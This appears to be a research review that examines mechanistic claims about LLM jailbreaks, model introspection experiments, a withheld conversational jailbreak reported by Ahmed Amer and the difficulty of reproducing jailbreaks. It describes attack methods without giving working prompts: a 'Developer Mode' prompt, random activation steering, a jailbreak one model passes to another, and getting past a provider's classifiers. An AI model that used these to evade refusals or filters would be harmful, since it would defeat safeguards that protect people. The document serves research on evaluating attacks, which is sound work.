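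In Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight changes in the early layers were enough on average. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, usually failed even after 20 changes. This comparison is a useful control because the earlier methods also chose features that looked relevant to refusal, so not every set of 20 plausible changes works. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine changes from layer 36 onward, and Qwen-3-8B needed about ten at layer 22.

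One of the jailbreaks told Llama that it was running in a privileged "Developer Mode". Two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal, one strengthening a feature that normally responds to harmful requests and the other weakening a feature that responds to harmless requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the prompt suppressed a sign of harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming. Their explanation for an early layer is less convincing. The refusal returned there after five changes, but the last one strengthened a feature linked to harmless questions, which should have made a refusal less likely. They think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

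LOCA mostly identifies refusals by the first word of the answer. In 10% of the Llama examples, the plain and jailbroken answers began with the same word, so the first word could not show whether the attack failed. Kumar and Ahuja therefore used a classifier to check the full answers to 50 of the Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA still stopped more of them than the other methods did.

They found that restoring a few features stopped the jailbreaks, but they did not test whether making the opposite changes in a plain request would cause the model to comply.

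LOCA has to match tokens between the jailbreak and the plain request, which differ in wording and length. Matching the request's tokens at random worked as well as more sensible methods. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in a plain harmful request carry similar safety information. If so, some patches may work by adding a general signal of harm, a problem that Ball and colleagues' experiments also had.

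### Changes that weaken refusal by accident

Random changes to a model's activations can break refusal too. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in random directions while giving them 100 harmful requests. Compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. When both the direction and the request were chosen at random, Llama-3-8B gave a harmful answer 17% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 10%. A later version of the paper's abstract gives a lower range, 1% to 13%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

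The random pushes were large, between 0.75 and 2 times the average length of the activations, and had the most effect in early and middle layers. If an equally hard push along a supposed jailbreak direction made Llama-3-8B's refusals fall by 15 points, that would not be evidence that the direction was special. A proper control must use many random directions, with pushes of the same strength at the same layer.

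Directions with an unrelated meaning can be poor controls as well. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering a model toward a particular data format weakened its refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) partly explains this. Trait directions that made attacks more successful, such as the one for sycophancy, pointed partly against the refusal direction, while those that made attacks less successful pointed partly along it. A researcher should therefore measure how much each control direction overlaps with the refusal direction.

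Even a direction that passes these controls may be one of many that work. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that refusal directions calculated by different methods acted through largely the same parts of the model, with an overlap of about 90% or more. It also found that such directions kept most of their effect after 85% to 96% of their entries were removed. Success with one direction therefore shows that the model has a route to refusal, but not exactly which direction a jailbreak changes.

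### Backups, mixtures and lucky finds

A model may have backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual one. If two attention heads can each produce a refusal, switching off either one alone has no effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) studied attackers who remove refusal by retraining a model's weights. When the attack could change every layer, copying in the original model's activations at one layer restored refusal, which pointed to damage in the lower layers. The researchers then protected those layers from retraining, and the attack succeeded through the upper layers instead. The explanation of the first attack was correct, but the model could also fail in other ways. The same is presumably true of attacks that use prompts, so finding a jailbreak's mechanism does not show that blocking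 it would make the model safe.

As a control, the study also transferred activations from a harmless comparison version. In a Llama model, these mostly preserved refusal at layers where activations from the attacked version suppressed it. This makes it less likely that the transfer itself caused the loss of refusal.

Patching can also create states that the model never reaches by itself, because a patched run combines values from two prompts. The combination may be unnatural even if each value is normal. Incoherent answers are a warning sign, and smaller patches and more closely matched prompts reduce the risk. Kumar and Ahuja prefer patching to steering because a patched value at least comes from a real run, while steering too strongly can make a model produce nonsense.

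Testing many components makes chance findings likely. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so if each head unrelated to the jailbreak had a 1% chance of passing a test by luck, about ten would pass. For a long jailbreak, LOCA searches among tens of millions of possible changes, because its autoencoder for Llama has over 100,000 features and the prompt has hundreds of tokens. A search that large is acceptable if the researcher chooses components on one set of requests, tests them on another, and reports how many they tried.

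The choice of score can also decide the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the score, or the way of producing the comparison run, could change which parts of a model seemed important. For example, *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) scored each patch by how likely the model became to write a standard opening such as "I'm sorry". Reading the complete answers showed that some patches had scored well even though the model went on to write "I'm happy", which starts with the same word.

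### Predicting what has not happened yet

Researchers can adjust an explanation until it fits results they have already seen, which is harder to do with a prediction made in advance. For instance, they could use only an internal measurement to predict which of 200 new requests the technique will work on, record those predictions, and then run the requests.

Many explanations fail on new types of attack. The probes that Kirch and colleagues trained, for example, predicted success well on familiar types but often did worse than guessing on new ones. Even accurate predictions would not prove a cause, because a byproduct can also predict an outcome, as a falling barometer predicts rain. The evidence is most convincing when a researcher names a component, predicts how much restoring it will raise refusals on new requests and in a different model, and then confirms the prediction by restoring it.

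Some internal findings hold across models. *HARC* found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and become less similar in the late layers. Because the separation appeared in all five families, it is reasonable to look for it in a sixth, though a particular jailbreak might exploit it differently there.

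### A jailbreak presented as the first of its kind

*In-Context Representation Hijacking*, which Yona, Sarid and colleagues released in December 2025, is the best-known published claim that a jailbreak uses a specific internal mechanism. They call their technique "the first jailbreak that hijacks in-context representations rather than surface tokens". They claim that context can give a harmless word a harmful meaning inside the model. The final version appeared in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

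The internal evidence comes from two ways of translating activations into words. One, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activations into word scores as if that layer were the last. The researchers applied it to one sentence in Llama-3-70B, with and without the jailbreak. With the jailbreak, the harmful word appeared in the later layers at the position of the harmless word, and even earlier at the word before it. The lens is rough, as the researchers acknowledge, and it showed no such change in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

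The harmful word may also have appeared at the preceding position simply because a model's late layers predict the next word. In that case, the lens was showing that prediction rather than a changed meaning.

The researchers therefore also used Patchscopes, which copies the activations for one word into a separate prompt designed to make the model name what they represent. On average across 29 harmful requests in Llama-3-8B, the harmless meaning dominated in the early layers, and the harmful meaning grew stronger in the later ones. The readings were so unstable that the researchers had to combine two positions and compare the results with a baseline.

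Patchscopes copies activations only to read them, so it does not test whether the change in meaning causes the model to comply. Testing that would require restoring the word's usual meaning during the jailbreak, or inserting the harmful meaning at an earlier layer, and then checking whether the model refused. The paper reports no such test. The jailbreak had also worked on all 29 requests. If the same shift in meaning occurs when the model refuses, the shift does not explain why some attempts succeed and others fail.

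According to the paper, it is "not clear" why the shift gets past refusal, but there are two possible reasons. The first is that the model may check for harm before the word's harmful meaning has formed, since changing the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B is most effective at layer 12, where the word still has its harmless meaning. The second is that the word may carry a mixture of both meanings, which is enough for the model to answer but not enough to trigger a refusal. Larger Gemma models refused more often when the context made the harmful meaning clearer, which supports the second reason.

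Later work on other attacks casts doubt on the simple version of the timing explanation. In the models that *SafeDepth* examined, a single late layer could reverse a refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that erasing the refusal direction in the final layer alone eliminated refusal. So the layer where researchers can best control refusal may not be the layer where the computation that determines refusal finishes.

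Another possible explanation for the whole effect is that the model understands a code word from context, as a human reader would. The paper includes a harmless version in which context gives one everyday word the meaning of another, and ChatGPT responds accordingly. Learning a word's meaning from context is an ordinary ability, and any model that has it must represent the new meaning somewhere. The shift is therefore probably real, but it is weak evidence of a new class of attack.

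The technique's results also do not distinguish it from ordinary prompt-level attacks. The paper reports a 74% success rate for Llama-3.3-70B, but this is an average StrongREJECT score, not the share of requests that worked, and harmful requests sent without the technique scored 28%. On GPT-4o the technique scored 31%, while other researchers had reported 62% for PAIR, an ordinary prompt-level attack.

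No published study appears to repeat or refute the internal measurements. The post on induction circuits mentions the paper as a case where a change in representation might really affect behavior, but does not test whether it does. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that process images, with harmless meanings in earlier layers and dangerous ones in later layers. That study, too, read the activations but did not change them.

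### What carries over to a closed model

Outsiders can run the text tests on a closed model and check predictions about its answers. This can show that a technique works and which features of the prompt it needs, but not which activations cause the result. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* states that the attack jailbroke Gemini 2.5 Flash "by manipulating its internal representations", but the researchers saw only Gemini's output, so they could not establish this.

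The same prompt may also work on an open-weight model and a closed one for different reasons. Even among open-weight models, LOCA restored refusal in the early layers of Llama but only in much later layers of Qwen and Gemma-3. An experiment on a model without filters can't show how a jailbreak got past a closed system's classifiers.

An internal explanation is more credible for a closed model if patching confirms it in several models from different developers, including large recent ones. But if a mechanism appeared in all five model families tested, the calculation used earlier for ten straight successes would still give a lower bound of only about 55% for the share of all families that have it. Applying that figure to the closed model also requires assuming that the model resembles the ones tested.

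The explanation also gains support if it correctly predicts something unusual about the closed model's answers. For example, Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion implies that style should affect the answers more than the quality of the argument does. Confirming this would count against ordinary persuasion, although another internal cause might produce the same pattern. To identify the cause directly, the developer would have to patch the closed model's own activations.

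The table pairs common forms of the claim with the explanation that a test most needs to rule out.

| Claim | Rival explanation | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The technique does not work by persuasion | The story or argument persuades the model | Compare it with text of the same meaning, length and style that lacks the supposed trigger |
| It works by weakening the refusal signal | The weaker signal is a byproduct | Restore the signal during the jailbreak, and weaken it equally in plain requests |
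| One component is responsible | Any change of that size would do, or the researcher found the component by luck | Patch it in both directions on new requests, with many random changes as controls |
| A word's changed meaning gets past refusal | The model reads a code word normally, and refusal fails for another reason | Insert the harmful meaning at earlier layers and see whether refusals return |
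| The mechanism is new | Known jailbreaks do the same thing | Apply the same patch to equally successful known jailbreaks |
| A closed model fails for the same reason as an open-weight one | The same text works through a different cause | Have the developer repeat the patching on the closed model |

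## Does a model's own account of its inner workings count as evidence?

Someone who cannot record a model's activations can still ask the model what is happening inside it. Ahmed Amer's post, online by February 2026, relies partly on models' answers to such questions. Amer describes a method, refined over 13 months, that overcomes trained refusal through conversation alone, usually lasting 10,000 tokens or more. Amer says it worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and describes it as an idea that a model can follow rather than a lie or a string of odd tokens.

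The post stands out for its explanation. Amer believes the method requires a form of metacognition, in which the model processes information about its own processing. In Amer's account, the model attends to an "internal signal" that provides information it couldn't otherwise get, and because this information is unintuitive but matches Amer's predictions, the model becomes more likely to accept the rest of the argument. Amer calls this "a big and inconvenient claim" and acknowledges possibly being "wrong entirely". An informal test suggested to Amer that the signal is real, but the post doesn't describe the test because that would reveal the method. No one appears to have published a follow-up or an independent test.

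### What follows from Amer's own description

The success rate is the easiest part to check. Amer reports 100% success with Claude Opus 4.5 on harmful chat requests from AgentHarm, a public benchmark, but doesn't give the number of requests, the number of tries, who or what judged the answers, or the success rate for the same requests without the jailbreak. Amer also writes that Opus 4.5 helped get an answer past Anthropic's classifiers. If so, the method got past a filter as well as the model's trained refusals.

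Amer had the impression that the method works better on more capable models, but describes this as a qualitative judgment. The method did not work at all on models below roughly 8 billion parameters. Small models may lose track of a long argument, which would produce the same pattern without any internal signal. Amer also found OpenAI's models the most resistant and Claude the least, so a model's training seems to matter as well as its capability. Developers have since released several stronger generations of models, so anyone who has the method could now check whether the trend continued.

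Amer used Opus 4.5 to pass the method to another copy of itself and to DeepSeek V3.2, which then complied with harmful benchmark requests. The receiving model saw only text that Opus 4.5 had written. Text alone is therefore enough to pass on the method, so it is a prompt-level attack, whatever it does inside the model.

Amer believes that passing a jailbreak between models is new, but *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) had already described how a person could jailbreak a model so that it became willing to jailbreak itself or other models. Those jailbroken models tried various strategies on the target, so passing on a single idea may still be new.

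Two other details make the claim easier to test. First, Opus 4.5 gave prohibited answers in a single response after reading a document of about 8,000 tokens that Amer wrote. Unlike a long conversation, which goes differently each time, a fixed document can be sent to many copies of a model, with one passage changed, to compare the results. Second, DeepSeek V3.2 is an open-weight model, so a researcher with the method could record its activations, look for the signal and try changing it. Such work is possible even on very large models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) changed the activations of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Amer asks for collaborators on this kind of work in the post.

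### Why a model's agreement is weak evidence

A model's account of its inner workings is special evidence only if the model has something like the privileged access that people have to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognize in themselves without watching their own behavior, while others have to infer it from outward signs. The paper also describes a model that seemed able to report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Later researchers found that the model's answers followed the style of the text it had just written, which anyone could have read.

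Much of what models write about themselves seems to come from general knowledge about AI. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The study measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual behavior, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

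| What the researchers asked, and of whom | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |

Other models' answers about themselves were at least as informative about a model's behavior as its own answers. Larger, newer models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own, which counts against the idea that self-knowledge simply grows with capability. But these questions were about behavior, and a model might have access to some internal state without being able to predict what it will do.

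Models' accounts of themselves also change with what they have just read. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. They could use a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state", although it did nothing. After Opus 4.5, the main model in Amer's account, used the tool, its rating fell by an average of 1.48 points. A neutral tool produced no change. The reassuring description alone produced the full effect, and in two of the four models the effect persisted even when they were told to ignore such language.

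A model may report an internal signal because it expects to find one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) illustrates this risk with a user who asks a model, "just between us", whether it really experiences things. The model could flatter the user by confiding that there is a kind of "presence", but it would do better to say that it doesn't know and isn't hiding anything.

Amer's strongest argument is that the models' reports are unintuitive, stable within each model and slightly different between model families. Habits shared by the models could also produce this pattern. When Lederman and Mahowald inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked the model what it was, Qwen3-235B said "apple" in 75% of its specific wrong answers. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Few people would have predicted that answer, and it was fairly consistent across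 the two model families, but it gave no information about the inserted concept.

Some evidence suggests that such reports are not only role-play. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models claimed inner experience more often when the researchers suppressed internal features linked to deception and role-play, and less often when they strengthened them. The researchers argue that a performance would have produced the opposite result. This is a reasonable objection to dismissing every such report as flattery, but it doesn't show that the reports are accurate. Suppressing those features may also have weakened a trained habit of denying inner experience.

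### Experiments where researchers knew the right answer

The best evidence that models have some access to their internals comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first released in October 2025. Lindsey used steering to insert a known concept, such as "dust", into a model's activations. He told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts", then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

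The model never reported an injection in 100 trials with nothing injected. Injecting concepts also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". A vaguer question, about whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, worked much worse. Opus 4.1 answered "yes" 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one, and only 2 of 50 replies suggested real awareness of the injected concept.

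Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through the model's own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own rather than just name the concept, though the study tests this only indirectly. The third condition matters most for Amer's claim. Lindsey notes that a model may recognize that it has been jailbroken by reading its own odd replies, which would not be introspection. After a conversation of 10,000 tokens, a model has plenty of its own text in which to find such signs.

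Several 2026 papers repeated the test on open-weight models, including *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, *Latent Introspection* by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, and a paper by Lederman and Mahowald.

| Study | Model | Injections reported | Reports with no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the concept named | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 54% at the best layer | 0 of 30 |
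| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 32% at the best layer | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different methods and scoring rules. The false-alarm rates of zero are also imprecise. By the calculation used earlier for ten straight successes, the true rate could be as high as about 3% if no false alarms occurred in 100 trials, and nearly 10% if none occurred in 30. Even 10% would be far below Qwen3-235B's 54%, so the basic effect is probably real.

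The models were much worse at identifying what had been injected. Qwen3-235B named the correct concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B at most 13%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably identify what it is. Steering also produced some absurd answers. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, 29% of the time it reported feeling as though it had hands.

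Later work found some of the components responsible. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model which one, scoring only the first word of the answer. Three models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, against 10% for guessing, though the team had kept only the concepts that models located best. Using activation patching, they found one small group of attention heads that affects whether a model reports a change and another that helps select the position. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, did better than one with 8 billion, so this kind of self-monitoring doesn't seem to require a large model. Amer, however, could not get the method to work below about 8 billion parameters.

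### How the prompt can create the report

A prompt can greatly change how often a model reports an injection. After Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's probability of answering "yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when there was an injection, but only from 0.2% to 0.8% when there was none. This gives Amer some support, because it suggests the right text can bring out an ability a model doesn't normally show. But the same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, and a poetic document raised Qwen's probability of a "yes" to 47% with nothing injected. Accuracy was about the same when the prompt falsely said the researchers had retrained the model's weights, so the model apparently couldn't tell what kind of change they had made.

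Detailed guidance can also make reports less reliable. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, prompts that hinted at what an injected thought would be like increased false alarms and reduced correct detections.

The same study found that removing Gemma's refusal direction unexpectedly raised correct detections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers think safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides some of what they can detect. This suggests another explanation for Amer's observations. If the method weakens refusal, the model may become more likely to report internal signals, whether or not those signals exist, so the reports could be an effect of the jailbreak rather than its cause. Nobody has tested whether a text-only jailbreak does this.

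The most relevant comparison is in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), which included a condition where the prompt said the model was obsessed with a certain concept but nobody changed the activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed able to detect real injections, often reported an injection here too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the altered prompt from a real injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting a general anomaly. Amer's method consists only of text, so a model's report of a strange internal signal could have the same cause.

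Their results don't refute Lindsey's. They couldn't test the same Claude models, and Lindsey had found that Claude could name an injected concept while correctly copying the sentence it was reading, which requires some separation between the concept and the text. But other work also suggests that success on these tasks may require little self-knowledge. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that, in small models, a general tendency to answer "yes" explained the whole apparent effect.

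In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time at its best setting, but a simple probe was right 99.1% of the time. Even on a model with random, untrained weights, a probe scored 37%, where guessing would give 11%. Such an alteration evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model could report it without any broader ability to inspect its internal processing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks, but neither universal nor reliable.

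### A fair test of the internal signal

In the injection experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had put the concept there. Nobody outside knows what Amer's signal is supposed to be, so a test would first have to pin that down:

1. The claimant writes down what each model will report, question by question, and gives the predictions to someone else before the test. The model must not see them.
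2. A questioner who doesn't know the predictions, or a script, asks the questions in fresh conversations with fixed wording. The model chooses from a list, and only its first word counts, so it can't build on its own earlier text.
3. Other copies of the model get sham instructions of the same length, style and confidence, which direct them to a signal that the testers invented.
4. Other models, and the same model without the instructions, try to guess the answers.
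5. On an open-weight model, researchers record the activations, identify the proposed signal, and change it to see whether the reports change too.

Suppose a model gives the predicted answer to 12 of 20 questions, each with four possible answers. If each answer were equally likely by chance, a model would match 12 or more predictions in only about 1 in 1,000 tests. But if models tend to favor certain answers, as Qwen favored "apple", they might give the predicted answers half the time even under sham instructions. A score of 12 or more would then occur in about a quarter of tests. The testers therefore have to measure the chance rate with the sham group instead of assuming it is one in four.

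Checking a model's report against its recorded activations also requires controls. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with probes for the same four states. A rating was linked as strongly to the probes for the other states as to the probe for its own. A match between a model's report and one probe therefore proves little until researchers have also compared the report with probes for other states.

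| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Sham instructions produce equally confident reports of the invented signal | The reports follow the text |
| Other models guess the answers just as well | The answers come from shared knowledge or habits |
| Changing the proposed signal changes the reports, and random changes of the same size don't | The model has some access to that signal |
| The jailbreak works just as well with the sham instructions | The jailbreak doesn't need the signal |

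The first three results require only questions about the signal. The last requires harmful requests, and it is the only one that bears on the jailbreak. A model could detect a real signal and still comply for an unrelated reason, such as a persuasive argument. Amer proposes a more rigorous test using "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a known property. This would be a good addition because the testers would again know the right answer.

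### Why LessWrong rejected the post

LessWrong's moderators rejected Amer's post under two standard rules, one against writing that relies heavily on AI and one against basic case studies of conversations with models. According to the rejection notice, such case studies are nearly always alike, they are usually less original than their writers think, and most seem to involve "Parasitic AI", the forum's term for chatbot personas that draw users into promoting them. The moderators add that they have not necessarily reviewed the case in detail, because they receive several like it every day.

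The rejection is almost no evidence about whether Amer is right, because a true account of a withheld method would probably have received the same notice as a false one.

LessWrong already barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text. By March 2026, it had announced stricter enforcement, with software that automatically rejects posts that score too high on a test for AI writing, including those by established members. The moderators argue that readers treat a post as testimony, and that an author who let a model write it may not be able to defend its claims. This reasoning applies strongly to Amer's post, since readers who can't see the method have only the author's word.

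Some members objected that the rules would lump carefully edited work together with junk. One asked why the policy mattered if the moderators would have to judge a post's quality anyway. Authors can ask the moderators for an exception before publishing.

Suppose three such posts arrive each day and a proper review takes half an hour. Reviewing them all would take about 550 hours a year. If one post in 1,000 were both true and important, rejecting them all unread would miss about one real finding a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many such posts are true and important, but missing a single weakness that affects most leading models could matter more than saving 550 hours of work.

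The harm also depends on whether the author has other ways to reach people who can test the claim. Amer had already written to several security inboxes and a few researchers, and the rejected post stayed online with a contact address. But Amer lost a wider audience, which might have included a collaborator with the computing power to study DeepSeek V3.2 or a reader who knew about the earlier work by Kritz and colleagues.

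## Why are unpublished jailbreaks hard to reproduce?

Readers of Amer's post could not try the method, so they could not confirm or refute the claim. Even with the method, they might not have been able to tell whether the claim was true, because a jailbreak can work one day and fail the next for reasons unrelated to the claimant's honesty.

"Reproducing" a jailbreak can mean repeating a result, extending the technique to new requests, or confirming the explanation for it.

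| What the tester does | What success would show | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the same text to the same system | The reported answer was real | The exact text, the settings and an unchanged system |
| Uses the method on new requests | The technique works beyond the claimant's examples | A reusable prompt, or instructions that a stranger can follow |
| Tests the explanation | The technique works for the stated reason | The text, and a model whose activations the tester can record and change |

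A claimant who withholds the exact text but describes the method prevents only an exact repeat, while withholding both prevents all three kinds of reproduction. If the claimant names an internal cause, researchers can still test whether changing it in an open-weight model reduces refusals, but they can't test whether the hidden prompt changes it.

Jailbreaks are much easier to reproduce when they have been published. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks, 22 from papers with code and 8 from the papers' text alone. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers had reported. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it, with an average absolute difference of 5.7 points. The procedure was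 biased toward success, because an agent got another chance to repair an attack that fell more than 10 points short, while attacks that beat the published figure weren't reviewed this way. Still, most of these attacks work roughly as described.

Even a published method can be hard to copy exactly. Fang and colleagues note that some papers leave out the sampling settings or the rules for retries, and that a small difference in a prompt's wording can change an attack's behavior without causing a visible error.

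### The same text can get a different answer

A model's answers vary partly by design. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. If token i has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is:

P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

A low temperature gives the highest-scoring tokens most of the probability. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the top token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

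In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

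The same prompt can get slightly different scores on different runs because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A provider processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a prompt's scores can therefore depend on which other requests arrive at the same time.

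These differences matter most when the model is close to undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a significant effect on tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none on tokens near 0 or 1. A jailbreak that barely works is therefore harder to repeat than one that makes refusal very unlikely. Jailbreaks may be even harder to repeat on models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences early in the reasoning could lead to completely different chains of thought.

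A model may refuse a harmful request in one run and comply in another. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent harmful requests repeatedly to models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random choices. The models' decisions to refuse or comply flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The seed should make no difference at temperature 0, so the flips there presumably came from numerical variation or from the judge that classified the responses. A single run agreed with the result of repeated runs 92.5% of the time. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three runs per prompt.

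Three runs are enough to spot an unstable refusal, but far too few to refute a claim about a technique that usually fails. For independent tries, the formula used earlier for repeated attempts gives the number of straight failures that would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the claimed rate were true:

| Claimed success rate per try | Straight failures needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
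| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |

A claimant who gives no success rate per try has therefore also not told anyone how many failures would count against the claim.

People who run a model on their own computers can remove the numerical variation. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a test on a smaller model, this increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same feature to SGLang, a widely available program for running models. Users of a closed model can't turn this feature on themselves.

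### The model behind the name may have changed

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a provider can update a model's weights, its safety rules or the computers that run it without changing the name customers use. It also cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests, so two people using the same service on the same day may not have reached the same system.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often such changes happen. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These probabilities always fluctuate slightly, so the team looked for sudden shifts far larger than a service's normal variation. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or about 0.86 per service per year. If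 changes came at a steady rate, a service would have about a 19% chance of changing at least once within three months.

The rate varied widely between providers. The team detected no changes in 19 OpenAI services, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

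The method cannot distinguish new weights from new server software. It would probably also miss the changes that matter most for jailbreaks. If a developer retrains a separate filter, the model's reply to "x" stays the same, so a jailbreak could stop working without any change in these measurements.

The system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before the user's text, can also change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) refers to three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates altered the system prompt for the version of Grok on the social network X.

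Some jailbreaks stop working because developers deliberately patch their models against them. After researchers released a collection of attack texts, the success rate of GCG's strings on GPT models fell to about 5%, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes to probable safety patches. Reporting a jailbreak to the developer also makes a fix more likely, and the fix may remove the best evidence that the jailbreak worked.

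Developers may not fix a jailbreak, though. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that a jailbreak posted publicly for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for every request tested. The paper also notes that a developer can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. This is dangerous for the public but useful for testing claims. Amer reported success with DeepSeek V3.2, so if the jailbreak failed on an original copy of that model, a later patch could not be the reason.

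### Settings, and the person typing

A chat app and a developer interface can give different results even when they use the same model. The app adds its own system prompt and may add memory, search results or filters. Struppek and colleagues tested three attacks through DeepSeek's developer interface. One needed only the user's message, another also needed control of the system prompt, and the third also required the attacker to write the start of the model's answer. The third attack would fail in an ordinary chat window even if the original report was accurate.

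Less visible settings also affect the results. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, an attack that rewords requests beat DeepInception by 32 percentage points. The rewording attack trailed by 50 points after the team changed how it searched and how many answers each attack could produce.

Jailbreaks that take a long conversation also depend on the claimant's skill. Each message responds to what the model has just written, so two conversations with the same opening soon need different follow-ups. If a technique takes 12 turns and the model must cooperate at every one, a 95% chance of cooperation per turn gives the whole conversation about a 54% chance of success. At 90% per turn the chance is 28%, and at 80% it is 7%. A tester who is slightly worse than the claimant at choosing replies could therefore fail at nearly every attempt.

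Replaying a saved conversation doesn't fully solve this. If the tester sends only the claimant's messages, those messages may not fit the model's new answers. If the tester also pastes in the model's old answers, the test shows whether the model will continue from that point, but not whether it would have reached it. Amer's fixed document would avoid this problem.

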